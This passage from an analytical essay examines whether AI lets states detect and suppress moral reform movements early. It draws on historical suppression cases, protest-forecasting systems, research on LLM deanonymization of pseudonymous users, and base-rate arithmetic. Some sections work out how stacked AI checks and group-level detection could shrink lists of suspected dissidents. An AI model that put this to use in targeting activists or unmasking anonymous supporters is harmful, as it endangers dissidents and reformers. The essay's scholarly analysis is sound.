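| 40 | 1% | 250 years | 33% |

Better detection would lower p, as in the second row. Fear could also lower r, as in the third row, because some people would never try. The two effects multiply.

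The last row might represent ten countries with four attempts each, where a success in any one country spreads to the others. Having many independent governments makes the wait much shorter, even if each is good at suppression. But they may not be very independent. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that autocrats increasingly share lessons, intelligence and resources, and that Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. If ten governments used the same methods against the same ideas, a movement would have fewer real chances than the table suggests.

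The weakest assumption is that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. A crushed movement may leave behind texts, martyrs and experienced organisers, which would help the next one. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and each failure doubles the chance of the next, the idea needs about six attempts on average. At four attempts a century, that is about 150 years instead of 2,500.

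A crushed movement may also leave people afraid, and the police learn from it too. Suppose each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success. Even if the first attempt has a 25 per cent chance, the idea has about a 58 per cent chance of never escaping, however many attempts follow. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance, that figure rises to 98 per cent. Mill's hope that truth gets through in the end therefore requires not only endless attempts but also odds that don't keep shrinking in this way.

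Some evidence suggests that large campaigns, at least, have become less likely to succeed. According to Harvard Magazine, the success rate of civil resistance movements fell from a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth first wondered whether this was a statistical effect of there being many more campaigns, but armed campaigns had also become less effective, even as they became rarer. Chenoweth thinks one cause is that governments have learned from earlier uprisings. They train soldiers and police not to sympathise with protesters and purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt.

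Campaigns with thousands of participants that aim to replace a government are weak evidence about emerging movements. They have already survived the stage at which early detection would matter most, and their goal threatens rulers more than a change in sexual morality usually does.

The odds can also improve for reasons unrelated to earlier attempts. Manchester's manufacturers were no braver than the Quakers whom opponents had silenced in Barbados a century earlier, but they had little to lose by signing a petition. If growing wealth or security lowers people's thresholds over time, an idea that had a 1 per cent chance in one century might have a 25 per cent chance in the next, unless detection improves just as fast.

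## What past suppression did to movements

Threshold models imply that a movement is easiest to stop before it goes public, and police files from Guatemala, where governments fought left-wing opponents for decades, support this. Sullivan (2016) found that dissent fell significantly when the police targeted the hidden work of building an organisation, such as meetings, training and fundraising, but escalated when they attacked protests already under way. Sullivan (2016), in *Undermining Resistance*, adds that the police used these hidden activities to identify young opposition groups and aimed early repression at those with the most radical demands. This is worrying for moral reform, because many reforms sounded radical when first proposed.

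*And the Heat Goes On* (Liu and Sullivan, 2021) uses an earthquake as something close to an experiment. It finds that in the districts where the earthquake did the most damage to the state's infrastructure, the security forces could no longer watch new movements or predict what they would do. Dissidents used the opening to organise, and the police overreacted to protests they would otherwise have prevented. The violence eased as the state rebuilt.

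Guatemala's security forces also kidnapped and murdered people on a huge scale, so these results may not hold for governments unwilling to do that. The results of suppression have varied much more in other countries.

### Germany's first homosexual movement

In 1897 the physician Magnus Hirschfeld founded the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee in Berlin, the first organisation to campaign for gay rights. It aimed to make the public more tolerant through science and to repeal Paragraph 175, the law against sex between men. Fairly lax censorship helped the movement grow quickly after the First World War. Hirschfeld opened an Institute for Sexual Science in 1919, gay and lesbian magazines went on public sale, and by the end of the 1920s the largest association claimed 48,000 members.

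The movement also came close to winning repeal of the basic offence. In October 1929 a parliamentary committee voted 15 to 13 to drop it from a draft criminal code, although the draft added penalties for male prostitution and for sex with men under 21. The governing coalition collapsed a few months later, and the draft never became law.

The authorities had known about all this from the start. Since the 1880s the Berlin police had kept a section for homosexual matters, with photographs and lists of names. They used this knowledge fairly leniently, letting bars stay open and working with Hirschfeld's committee against blackmailers.

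The Nazis took power in January 1933 and shut down the clubs, organisations and magazines. On 6 May students ransacked the institute, and four days later the Nazis burned much of its library in a public square. Hirschfeld was abroad and died in France in 1935. Mass arrests came later. In October 1934 the secret police ordered forces across Germany to send in lists of men known to be homosexual, and in 1935 the government rewrote Paragraph 175 to make convictions easier. Courts convicted fewer than 1,000 men in 1934 and more than 8,500 in 1938. The old lists were only one source of cases, as many began with a denunciation or with names that interrogators got from men already in custody. Still, the officers who first compiled the lists did not know that a government like this one would inherit them.

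In 1933, Germany's gay rights movement had tens of thousands of members, a research institute and supporters in parliament. The Nazis destroyed its organisations within months. A government willing to jail and kill people on a large scale doesn't need to detect a movement early to destroy it.

The German movement took decades to recover. West Germany kept the Nazi wording of Paragraph 175 until 1969, and its courts convicted roughly 50,000 men under it. An attempt to refound Hirschfeld's committee in 1949 failed, and large-scale activism returned only in 1971. Denmark had stopped punishing sex between adult men in 1933, Switzerland in 1942 and Sweden in 1944. If Germany would otherwise have changed its law at about the same time, the Nazis delayed reform by roughly 25 to 40 years.

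The movement's ideas survived abroad. A German-language gay magazine kept publishing in Zurich. Henry Gerber, who had come across the movement as an American soldier in occupied Germany, founded the Society for Human Rights in Chicago in 1924. The police broke it up the next year, but Harry Hay heard about it as a young man, two decades before he founded the Mattachine Society.

### Protestants in Spain

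Spain had far fewer Protestants. In the 1550s there were two main circles, one in Seville with a little over 100 members and a smaller one in Valladolid. The Inquisition, a court that enforced Catholic doctrine on the crown's behalf, uncovered them in 1557 and 1558, partly through books smuggled from Geneva. The retired emperor Charles V, who had failed to contain Luther in Germany, wrote to his daughter, then governing Spain, that if she didn't crush the heresy at the beginning, he couldn't promise that anyone could later.

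Over the next few years the authorities burned dozens of members after public ceremonies. The crown banned Spaniards from studying at most foreign universities, and the Inquisition lengthened its list of forbidden books. Organised Protestantism did not return to Spain for about 300 years. A group of monks had escaped from Seville before the arrests, and one of them, Casiodoro de Reina, published a complete Spanish Bible in Basel in 1569. Spanish-speaking Protestants still use revised versions of it, but it had almost no effect inside Spain for three centuries.

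Charles had pursued the same policy in the Netherlands, where the courts executed at least 1,300 people for heresy between 1523 and 1566. That is far more than the number of Protestants the Inquisition had burned in Spain by then, yet Protestantism won in the northern provinces. Dutch Protestants could retreat to Emden or London and come back, many town magistrates disliked enforcing the heresy laws, and powerful nobles took the rebels' side. Some historians, including Henry Kamen, also doubt that Protestantism ever had much appeal in Spain. If they are right, it would have stayed small there even without the Inquisition.

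The Spanish Inquisition held surprisingly few trials. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) uses records of 67,521 trials and estimates that there were about 136,000 between 1478 and 1834, or roughly 380 a year nationwide. A given Spaniard was therefore unlikely ever to face one. Cases began with secret denunciations, and the main evidence nearly always came from the accused person's relatives and acquaintances. More than a quarter of the trials were about things people had said or written. Much of the Inquisition's effect came from fear, as intended. One theologian wrote in a guide for inquisitors that the aim of a trial and execution was to serve the public good and "put fear into others".

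Drelichman and colleagues also tested whether the effects of persecution persist today. For each municipality, they calculated the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They compared this with present-day schooling, trust, churchgoing and income, using night-time light to estimate income. Median income is €19,450 a head in municipalities with no recorded trials, and below €18,000 where the Inquisition was active in more than three years out of four. Compared with no trials, trials in half of all years are associated with a share of people with higher education that is 2.7 percentage points lower, against an average of 47.5 per cent. Heavily persecuted municipalities also have lower trust and higher church attendance. If persecution caused the whole income difference, Spain's output would be 4.1 per cent higher today without it.

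They don't claim to have proved that it did, because the inquisitors might have gone after places that were already poor or devout. The evidence suggests otherwise, since persecution was five times as intense in towns with a hospital, a sign of local wealth in the sixteenth century. But once the researchers allow for this, the estimated effect on income shrinks by a third and the effect on churchgoing by about half.

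Their result about the Carlists matters more for moral change than the one about income. The Carlists were an ultra-conservative, very religious movement that fought civil wars after Spain abolished the Inquisition in 1834. In Catalonia, Valencia and the Balearic Islands, past persecution predicts where the Carlists later had clubs and active supporters. That suggests the Inquisition influenced political attitudes for decades or longer after it ended.

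None of this measures the effect on Protestantism. The same national bans applied in every municipality, including the roughly half with no recorded trials, so comparing municipalities can't show what Spain would have been like without the Inquisition.

### Abolitionist mail in the American South

American slaveholders easily detected the abolitionist movement because it mailed them its publications. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, then less than two years old, began posting large numbers of newspapers and tracts, many to ministers and other prominent people in the South. On 29 July a mob broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and took the abolitionist papers. The next night a crowd of about 2,000 watched the papers burn.

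The postmaster asked Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, what to do. Kendall answered that he had no legal power to exclude the papers, but that he wouldn't order anyone to deliver them. President Andrew Jackson then asked Congress to ban "incendiary" publications from the southern mails. Congress refused, and in 1836 it passed a law forbidding postmasters to hold back mail. Southern postmasters ignored this law until the Civil War.

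In the North, suppression helped the abolitionists. The society had about 200 local branches in 1835 and more than 1,000 two years later. In October 1835, a mob broke up an abolitionist meeting in Utica, New York, which so disgusted the rich landowner Gerrit Smith that he joined the abolitionists and became one of their main funders. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that set aside all petitions about slavery, and abolitionists responded with petitions carrying hundreds of thousands of names. Northerners who cared little about slavery often wanted to protect their own right to use the mail or petition Congress. However, the society was already growing fast before the mob in Charleston acted, so the backlash can't explain all of its growth.

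Suppression of the antislavery movement worked in the South. In 1827 the Quaker editor Benjamin Lundy counted 130 antislavery societies in the United States, 106 of them in slave states. These societies were mild and already fading by the early 1830s. After 1835, white critics of slavery in most of the South fell silent or left. In 1836 Angelina Grimké, a South Carolina slaveholder's daughter living in the North, published an appeal to southern women, and officials in Charleston warned that they would jail her if she came home. The South gave up slavery because it lost the Civil War, not because it was persuaded.

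### The FBI's secret programmes

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran covert programmes, known together as COINTELPRO, against American political groups. It first targeted the Communist Party, then the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalists and the student New Left. Agents planted informers, forged letters, fed damaging stories to journalists and set members against each other. A Senate committee later counted 2,370 actions that headquarters had approved.

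Early detection was an explicit aim of the FBI. In March 1968 its headquarters told field offices to identify potential troublemakers among Black nationalists and neutralise them before they could turn to violence. Headquarters also wanted to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unify the movement, and thought Martin Luther King might become one.

The FBI tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. It tapped his phones from 1963, and in 1964 it sent him recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. But by then his movement had churches, money and allies in Congress. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

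Smaller groups fared worse under suppression. In December 1969 Chicago police shot and killed Fred Hampton, a 21-year-old leader of the Black Panther Party, in a raid on his flat. An FBI informer had supplied the floor plan.

*How Social Movements Die* (2015), by the political scientist Christian Davenport, studies one of these groups in detail. The Republic of New Africa began in Detroit in 1968 and wanted an independent Black country in five southern states, as well as reparations for slavery. Local and federal police watched it almost from the beginning, so Davenport could draw on thousands of pages of their files. He found that neither repression nor internal quarrels alone explain its decline. The group tried to prepare its members for what it expected the police to do, while the police tried to catch it unprepared. Raids and arrests used up its time and money. Members also knew there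 were informers among them, which made existing disputes much harder to settle because a rival might be a spy. The group split and shrank, but some of its members helped found a national coalition in 1987 that continued to demand reparations.

The sociologist David Cunningham compared the FBI's campaigns against the New Left and the Klan in *There's Something Happening Here* (2004). The bureau wanted to eliminate the New Left, but only to restrain the Klan's violence. Cunningham argues that the Klan nonetheless suffered more lasting damage, because it depended on secrecy and informers destroyed that. The New Left was a loose collection of campus groups with little central organisation to attack. He also found that the number of FBI actions in a place depended more on the bureau's internal routines than on how much protest there was, because agents had to propose actions even in quiet towns.

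Infiltration therefore worked best on small, tight groups that already had serious disagreements. It's much harder to say what infiltration prevented, because the Black Panthers and the main New Left organisation were splitting for reasons of their own, and the FBI had a strong incentive to claim credit.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's ministry of state security, the Stasi, had far more people. The BStU, the agency that looked after its files, says that by 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* gives a lower number of informers, about 174,200 in 1989.

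The Stasi also knew the opposition in detail. In a report dated 1 June 1989, published in English by German History in Documents and Images as *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, it counted about 160 groups, including 39 that worked on ecology, 35 on peace and 10 on human rights. The groups had about 2,500 people in total, of whom about 600 sat on leading committees and 60 made up the "hard core". That was about one activist for every 6,500 inhabitants in a country of about 16 million, and the Stasi had 36 full-time employees for each activist.

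Over half the groups had formed before 1985, so the authorities had had years to get rid of them. The report admits that their efforts hadn't worked. Whenever the state dissolved some groups, as many new ones appeared.

In the 1950s the state jailed its opponents, including at least 140 pastors. By the 1970s it wanted Western money and a better reputation abroad. According to the Stasi Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's files, the Stasi therefore often replaced prosecution with *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". Officers spread rumours, arranged for people to fail at work and encouraged members of a group to suspect one another. Most groups met under the protection of the Protestant churches, which the Stasi never fully infiltrated.

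Informers came to lead some of the opposition groups, but the East German government still fell. According to the Stasi Mediathek, the lawyer Wolfgang Schnur advised a new group, Democratic Awakening, while informing on it, and became its chairman. The chairman of the new East German Social Democrats was also an informer.

A history by Walter Süß, published by Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, explains much of the reason. The Stasi knew in detail about activists' plan to watch the vote count in the May 1989 local elections and expose fraud. But Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, had ordered that outsiders must not notice any countermeasures, which made it impossible to stop the observers in East Berlin, where there were many Western journalists. The activists proved the fraud, even though the police detained 72 people in Leipzig, where there were fewer reporters.

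Support from Moscow was disappearing as well. Süß argues that by April a conversation with a senior KGB officer had shown Mielke that he couldn't count on Soviet help with a violent crackdown. Then Hungary opened its western border, and in September more than 41,000 East Germans left illegally. On 31 August Mielke asked one of his generals whether "17 June" would break out the next day, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*. He meant the 1953 uprising, which Soviet tanks had crushed.

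On 2 October 1989, up to 20,000 people marched in Leipzig. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989* describes how police with helmets, batons and dogs met them with the most brutal force the city had yet seen. A week later 70,000 marched. The 8,000 security forces on hand had no orders from Berlin to intervene and eventually withdrew, according to Revolution89's *9 October in Leipzig*. Local officials didn't want to attack such a crowd without explicit backing, and Egon Krenz, the party secretary who could have given it, was busy plotting to remove the country's leader, Erich Honecker. It is still unclear whether anyone had issued an order to shoot, as the eyewitness Schneider notes in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*. Honecker fell eight days after the second march, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

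The 2,500 activists didn't bring down the government alone. Most of the protesters on Leipzig's ring road had never been on a list of opponents because, much as Kuran's theory predicts, they had kept their views to themselves until that autumn. The Stasi had kept organised opposition down to a few thousand people for most of the decade, but it failed once East Germans had a way out of the country and the Stasi's own side no longer wanted to fight.

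Better detection would hardly have helped. In early September the Stasi wrote a blunt and largely accurate paper that blamed the departures on travel restrictions, shortages, worn-out factories and overbearing bosses. Honecker was ill, and his deputy didn't want the leadership to discuss the paper. Two days after the paper's date, the Stasi reported that party members were hardly distinguishable from everyone else, according to a collection of its reports from the Bundesarchiv. Stasi officers were tired too. Some avoided meeting informers after 5 p.m. to keep their evenings free, and a monthly bonus of 150 marks didn't change much.

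### What separated the outcomes

| Target | Size when the authorities acted | Force | Help from outside | Enforcers | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish Protestants, 1557–62 | Under 200 | Executions | Exiles, with no way back | Willing, and neighbours informed | Gone for about 300 years |
| German homosexual movement, 1933 | Tens of thousands | Prison and camps | A few groups abroad | Willing | Set back by decades |
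| US abolitionists, 1835 | About 200 branches | Mobs and blocked mail | The whole North | Willing only in the South | Silenced in the South, grew in the North |
| US Black nationalists, 1967–71 | Hundreds to a few thousand | Informers, forgery, raids | Little | Willing until the public found out | Several groups collapsed, some demands survived |
| East German opposition, 1989 | About 2,500 | Mostly covert | Churches, Western media, an open border | Tired and divided | The government fell |

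The movements that succeeded weren't consistently larger than those that failed. The largest movement in the table was crushed, and one of the smaller ones outlasted its government. Size mattered when the authorities had limits on the violence they would use. East Germany's police were prepared to beat 20,000 marchers but not to shoot at 70,000. China's leaders faced even larger crowds in Beijing in June 1989 and sent in the army. The second premise therefore fits cautious governments best, since ruthless ones can still crush a movement after it has grown.

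Refuge elsewhere usually kept an idea alive but did not bring it back to the place that had suppressed it. Reina's Bible and the Zurich magazine both lasted, but neither weakened the regime that had made it necessary. Refuge helped the abolitionists much more, because the North shared a government with the South and could eventually outvote and outfight it. East Germans had something similar in West Germany, which broadcast to them every evening and gave citizenship to anyone who got out.

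Suppression has depended on loyal enforcers, and this is the condition that AI could change most. Spain's inquisitors relied on neighbours to inform, and the Nazis relied on police officers to make arrests. In Leipzig the authorities had the information and the men, but nobody wanted to give the order to use force. A system that only read messages would have found the same 160 groups a few years earlier, but to change what happened on 9 October, it would have had to replace the people who hesitated.

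### The movements that left no files

These cases are a poor sample because they mostly come from agencies whose files became public. Researchers can study the FBI's programmes in detail because burglars stole documents from one of its offices in 1971, and the Stasi's because crowds occupied its buildings while officers were still destroying paper. Guatemala's police archive turned up in a warehouse in 2005. Secret police who stay in power and keep their files locked up rarely appear in this research, and they may well be the best at suppressing movements.

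Surviving archives also have gaps. Drelichman and colleagues can't always tell whether a town with no recorded trials had no heretics or lost its trial records. The most effective early suppression would look the same in the records as an absence of dissent.

Gerber's Chicago society shows how little such a movement leaves behind. In 1925 the police arrested several of its handful of members and took Gerber's papers, which they never returned. He also lost his job at the post office. Historians know the story mostly because Gerber lived long enough to write it down for a gay magazine in 1962. Without that article, little record of the first gay rights organisation in the United States would survive beyond its charter in the Illinois state records.

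## How early AI can find a movement, and how often it errs

The argument's third premise is that AI lets states and platforms find reform movements while they are small. People who defend it tend not to distinguish three tasks: predicting when and where people will protest, learning more about someone already under suspicion (such as the real name behind an anonymous account), and discovering a group that the authorities have no reason to look for. The premise depends mostly on discovery, which is the hardest of the three and the one researchers have tested least.

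### Forecasting protests

The best-documented early forecasting system is EMBERS, which a team led from Virginia Tech built with funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. From 2012 it issued forecasts around the clock for ten Latin American countries, using sources such as news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates. Each forecast of unrest gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest and their reason. MITRE, a research organisation, independently scored the forecasts against a list of events that its analysts compiled each month from newspapers.

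*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in month 36 of the programme, EMBERS forecast 79 per cent of the events on the list (its recall), and 87 per cent of its forecasts matched a real event (its precision). On average, a forecast came 9.76 days before newspapers reported the event, so the warning before the event itself was probably a little shorter.

High precision is easier to achieve when events are common, and the ten countries together had hundreds of protests and strikes a month. Still, EMBERS made almost twice as many fully accurate forecasts in 2013 as a model that only projected recent history forward.

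EMBERS did best on planned protests. Organisers of large protests have to announce the time and place, so one part of the system searched for calls to protest and worked out the date from phrases such as "next Saturday". This part produced about 68 per cent of the alerts during the huge wave of protests in Brazil in June 2013. But EMBERS missed the start of that wave, which began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais. An earlier paper on the system, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), counts Brazil as a success because the forecasts followed the rise and fall in the number of protests, but the missed start matters more for early detection.

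Muthiah and colleagues explain such misses by sorting unrest according to whether anyone knows its cause and its timing in advance.

| | Known cause | Unknown cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known timing** | Planned events, such as a march that a union has announced | Recurring events, such as clashes that often follow Friday prayers in some countries |
| **Unknown timing** | Spontaneous events, such as the Brazilian protests of 2013 | "Black swan" events, such as the rise of Islamic State |

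They think it may be impossible to forecast how a black swan event, such as the sudden rise of a small group, begins. Once such a movement is under way, they expect models to be able to follow its momentum.

An emerging moral movement belongs near that corner of the table, and it may not protest at all for years. EMBERS would have had no protests to forecast from the Quakers who questioned slavery in the 1680s or from the secret cells of the Mattachine Society. Its warnings come ten days before a demonstration, whereas detecting a movement early can mean finding it decades before it wins.

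Even a few days' warning can help an authority, though. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) compares two Chinese cities where people planned to protest against chemical plants on the same day in May 2013. In Chengdu, the city government saw the calls online, turned the weekend into working days and made students go to school. A few hundred people protested there, compared with more than 10,000 in Kunming. Other differences between the cities may have affected turnout. Chengdu's officials didn't need to identify any organisers to take these measures.

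Qin and colleagues also tested whether a simple alarm could give such a warning. It would go off whenever anyone in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) used one of their strike-related words on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Between 2010 and 2012 it would have caught 115 of 130 strikes a day ahead. It would also have gone off on 104,241 of the 346,020 days they checked, counting each prefecture separately, or about 900 alarms for every strike it caught.

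They then read the strike posts from the 100 busiest of those days in about two hours. At that speed, one person working full-time could read everything in a year (2,080 hours), which would cover three years of strikes across China. They also found 14 strikes that were missing from their list. However, they didn't test whether a reader would have spotted the strikes on quieter days. In a sample of 1,000 posts containing strike words, only five were about a strike that hadn't started yet.

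The same posts helped the strikers. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* that social media spread protests and strikes from city to city between 2009 and 2017 despite strict censorship. They also found that social media spread protests and strikes from one cause to another, for example from corruption to the environment, and made waves of simultaneous protests in many cities much more likely.

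Recent attempts to forecast unrest with language models have been less impressive than EMBERS. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) used small language models to forecast from Bolivian headlines whether protesters would block a major road somewhere in the country the next day. Given one day with a roadblock and one without, their best system rated the roadblock day as riskier about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did only modestly better than a forecast based on seasonal patterns alone.

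Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave two models from 2024 a country's name and a date, and asked whether armed conflict there would escalate in the next 30 days. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language coverage. GPT-4o never predicted it in the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five real escalations. A simple statistical model that used recent violence, but not the country's identity, beat both overall. The two models are far behind the best ones of late 2026 and were given almost no information, so this is weak evidence about what a government could do now.

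### Identifying people already under suspicion

AI is much better at finding out who somebody is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked AI agents to identify each person from a description based on their posts. The agents named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each search cost $1 to $4 and replaced what could be hours of work by a human investigator.

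People who once linked their accounts to their real names are easier to identify than most, so the 67 per cent figure is probably too high for people who are careful. But small movements have often depended on pseudonyms, as England's Homosexual Law Reform Society did. An authority that disliked such a campaign could now try to identify its anonymous supporters for a few dollars each.

This makes it easier to break up a known movement but doesn't reveal an unknown one. Every user in the Hacker News test had a profile to find, and Lermen and colleagues point out that any guess is likely to be wrong when a match probably doesn't exist.

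### Searching a whole population

That problem is worse for an authority that searches everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers who rely on prediction face a "calibration dilemma". Any system that rates people as risky needs a cut-off. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment angers the public, while raising it to spare the innocent means missing opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm who a known suspect is, but think it is far less reliable at picking out risky people from millions whom the state has no particular reason to suspect.

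Their main reason is the base rate, the share of a population that has the feature a detector is looking for. In their example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats to the regime. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, both about threats and about everyone else, would catch about ten real threats. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. A person it flags would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real threat.

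This arithmetic depends on the error rate, so better AI can change it, although they write that "no amount of processing power" can. For example, a second detector, equally accurate and with mistakes unrelated to those of the first, could check everyone on the list, and a third could then check whoever is left.

| Checks that a person must fail to stay on the list | Real threats on the list | Innocent people on the list |
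| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | about 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | about 1 |

The odds that a randomly chosen person is a threat start at about 1 to 100,000, and each check that flags the person multiplies them by 99. After three such checks, the odds are nearly 10 to 1 that the person is a threat. The extra checks take little work, since the second covers only about 10,000 people and the third about 110. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that alerts will pile up if humans have to verify every one, but AI could do much of the verifying.

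An authority with enough staff may not need a short list. In East Germany, a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would have wrongly flagged about 160,000 people, fewer than two for each full-time Stasi employee.

How many false alarms a ruler will accept depends on how bad they seem compared with missing a real organiser. If a ruler thinks missing one organiser is 2,000 times as bad as harassing one innocent person, it makes sense for that ruler to act against all 10,000 people on the first list. Rulers who worry about public anger would set that ratio much lower. But that anger depends on people noticing what has happened to them, and someone whose posts are quietly shown to fewer people may never find out.

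### Whether the checks repeat each other's mistakes

The three-check calculation fails if the checks make the same mistakes, and language models often do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this should have happened less than once.

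Kohli used the correlation between the judges' errors to calculate their number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges they were worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the figure above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

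Other tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong answer. This may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

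Some innocent people resemble dissidents so closely that almost any check would flag them. A journalist who interviews activists goes to the same meetings, and an activist's sister phones every day. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in 20 of the 10,000 innocent people on the first list are like this. Then about 500 of them will stay on the list alongside the ten real threats, however many checks the authority adds. That is much worse than one false alarm, but the list is still about a twentieth of its original length, and a police force could investigate 510 people.

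An authority could also make the checks less alike by basing them on different evidence. Kohli's judges all read the same sentences, whereas a state might compare someone's messages with their movements and payments. An extra check on the same kind of evidence can also help a lot if it is a better one. Lermen and colleagues tried to match LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts, first with a quick search for similar profiles and then by having stronger models reason about the best candidates. When they required 99 per cent of the matches to be right, the search alone identified 4.4 per cent of people, and the search plus reasoning identified 45.1 per cent.

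I think the harder limit is that much of what an authority wants to know hasn't happened yet. Membership of a banned group is a present fact that records may show, but someone who complains today may not yet know whether they will organise others next year. An officer trying to stop the riot in Granovetter's threshold model with one early arrest has the same problem. Extra checks can't find evidence that doesn't exist, so AI should be much better at identifying current dissidents than at predicting future ones.

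### Finding groups instead of individuals

An authority could avoid some of this by looking for groups, since members of a movement usually talk to one another. Suppose a poor detector flags only half of a movement's members, along with 1 per cent of everyone else. The authority divides a million people into groups of 30 and raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least five people in the same group. A group made up entirely of members would have about 15 people flagged, so it would almost always trigger the alarm. An ordinary group would reach five by chance about once in 86,000 times. With only about 33,000 groups, there would probably be no false alarms.

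This again assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, but people in the same group tend to talk about the same things. If the detector misreads one member of a class on civil disobedience, it will probably misread the others.

Shala, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms*, tested whether a small model from 2024 could spot sudden waves of outrage in Reddit discussions. The detector raised an alarm only if at least three people were joining in the hostility. It caught 59 of 60 outrage threads, after an average of about nine comments from four people, and wrongly flagged 13 of 60 calm ones.

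Half of the threads in that test were outrage threads. If only one in 1,000 were, then among 100,000 threads the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 real cases and raise about 21,600 false alarms. Requiring a thread to involve several people didn't solve this base-rate problem, at least for a cheap model working alone.

*Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* (Pera and Aiello, 2025) is probably the closest published test of discovery. Pera and Aiello built classifiers to recognise comments in which people take part in collective action on any topic, from naming a shared problem to reporting what they have done about it. The classifiers made many mistakes on single comments, with the small model scoring 0.65 and the best large one 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

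They then used the small model on about 720,000 Reddit comments from 2018 that mentioned climate change, and ranked communities by how many of these comments showed participation. Some communities that rarely mentioned the climate ranked high, including one about that year's US midterm elections, so a count of climate words would have missed them. A classifier that is often wrong about single comments can therefore still provide useful information about a community.

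Finding an unknown movement would be harder. The communities were public, some were among the largest on Reddit, and the researchers had already chosen climate change as the subject. The training comments came from forums about activism and rights. The classifier might not notice a few friends who had begun to doubt a moral rule but didn't yet think of themselves as part of a movement.

Finding a group can also be easier than predicting whether it will succeed. Most small groups with unusual views never change anything, and an authority that wanted to stop only those that would succeed would have to make that prediction. An authority willing to stop all of them would only need to map who is connected to whom, as Facebook does with networks of accounts. That authority would still have the same problem as the Stasi, which kept breaking up groups only for new ones to replace them.

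### Evasion and bad data

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons for thinking that better AI won't help. The first is that people adapt. Once the authorities rely on certain words or physical movements, people use coded language, switch to private chats or leave their phones at home. In China in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper. People can also evade a system by accident. EMBERS badly underestimated protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014, probably in part because people wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which it couldn't read.

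Newer systems depend less on particular words. When Pera and Aiello deleted the words most associated with collective action from their test comments, or replaced them with random ones, their classifier found participation about as often as before. Avoiding the obvious words may therefore not protect a movement much, though the test doesn't show that the classifier could interpret a deliberate code.

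The other reason is that officials distort the data. Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look loyal, and companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how well they work. Reading what citizens write avoids some of this distortion. Two to seven months before being charged with corruption, Chinese officials in the posts that Qin and colleagues studied appeared alongside corruption-related words about ten times as often as similar officials who weren't charged. But 133 of the 200 officials charged had not appeared in any such post by two months before the authorities acted.

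Adaptation is the stronger of these two objections, but it protects a moral reform movement less than it protects a conspiracy. Conspirators need to reach only each other and can keep using a code that outsiders don't understand. A reform movement has to persuade strangers, so hiding from a detector also hides it from the people it needs to convince. If gay Americans had stayed hidden well enough to escape any search, their relatives and colleagues would never have learned that they knew someone gay.

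## What states have done with AI surveillance of dissent

The argument's fourth premise is that those who can detect reform movements early will use that ability against them. The best evidence about governments comes from China, where researchers have measured what censors delete, what the police buy and whom they arrest. Most of these measurements predate modern language models, and none covers a moral reform movement from start to finish.

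### What China's censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded each post soon after it appeared, then checked repeatedly whether it was still there. Censors deleted about 13 per cent of posts, usually within a day.

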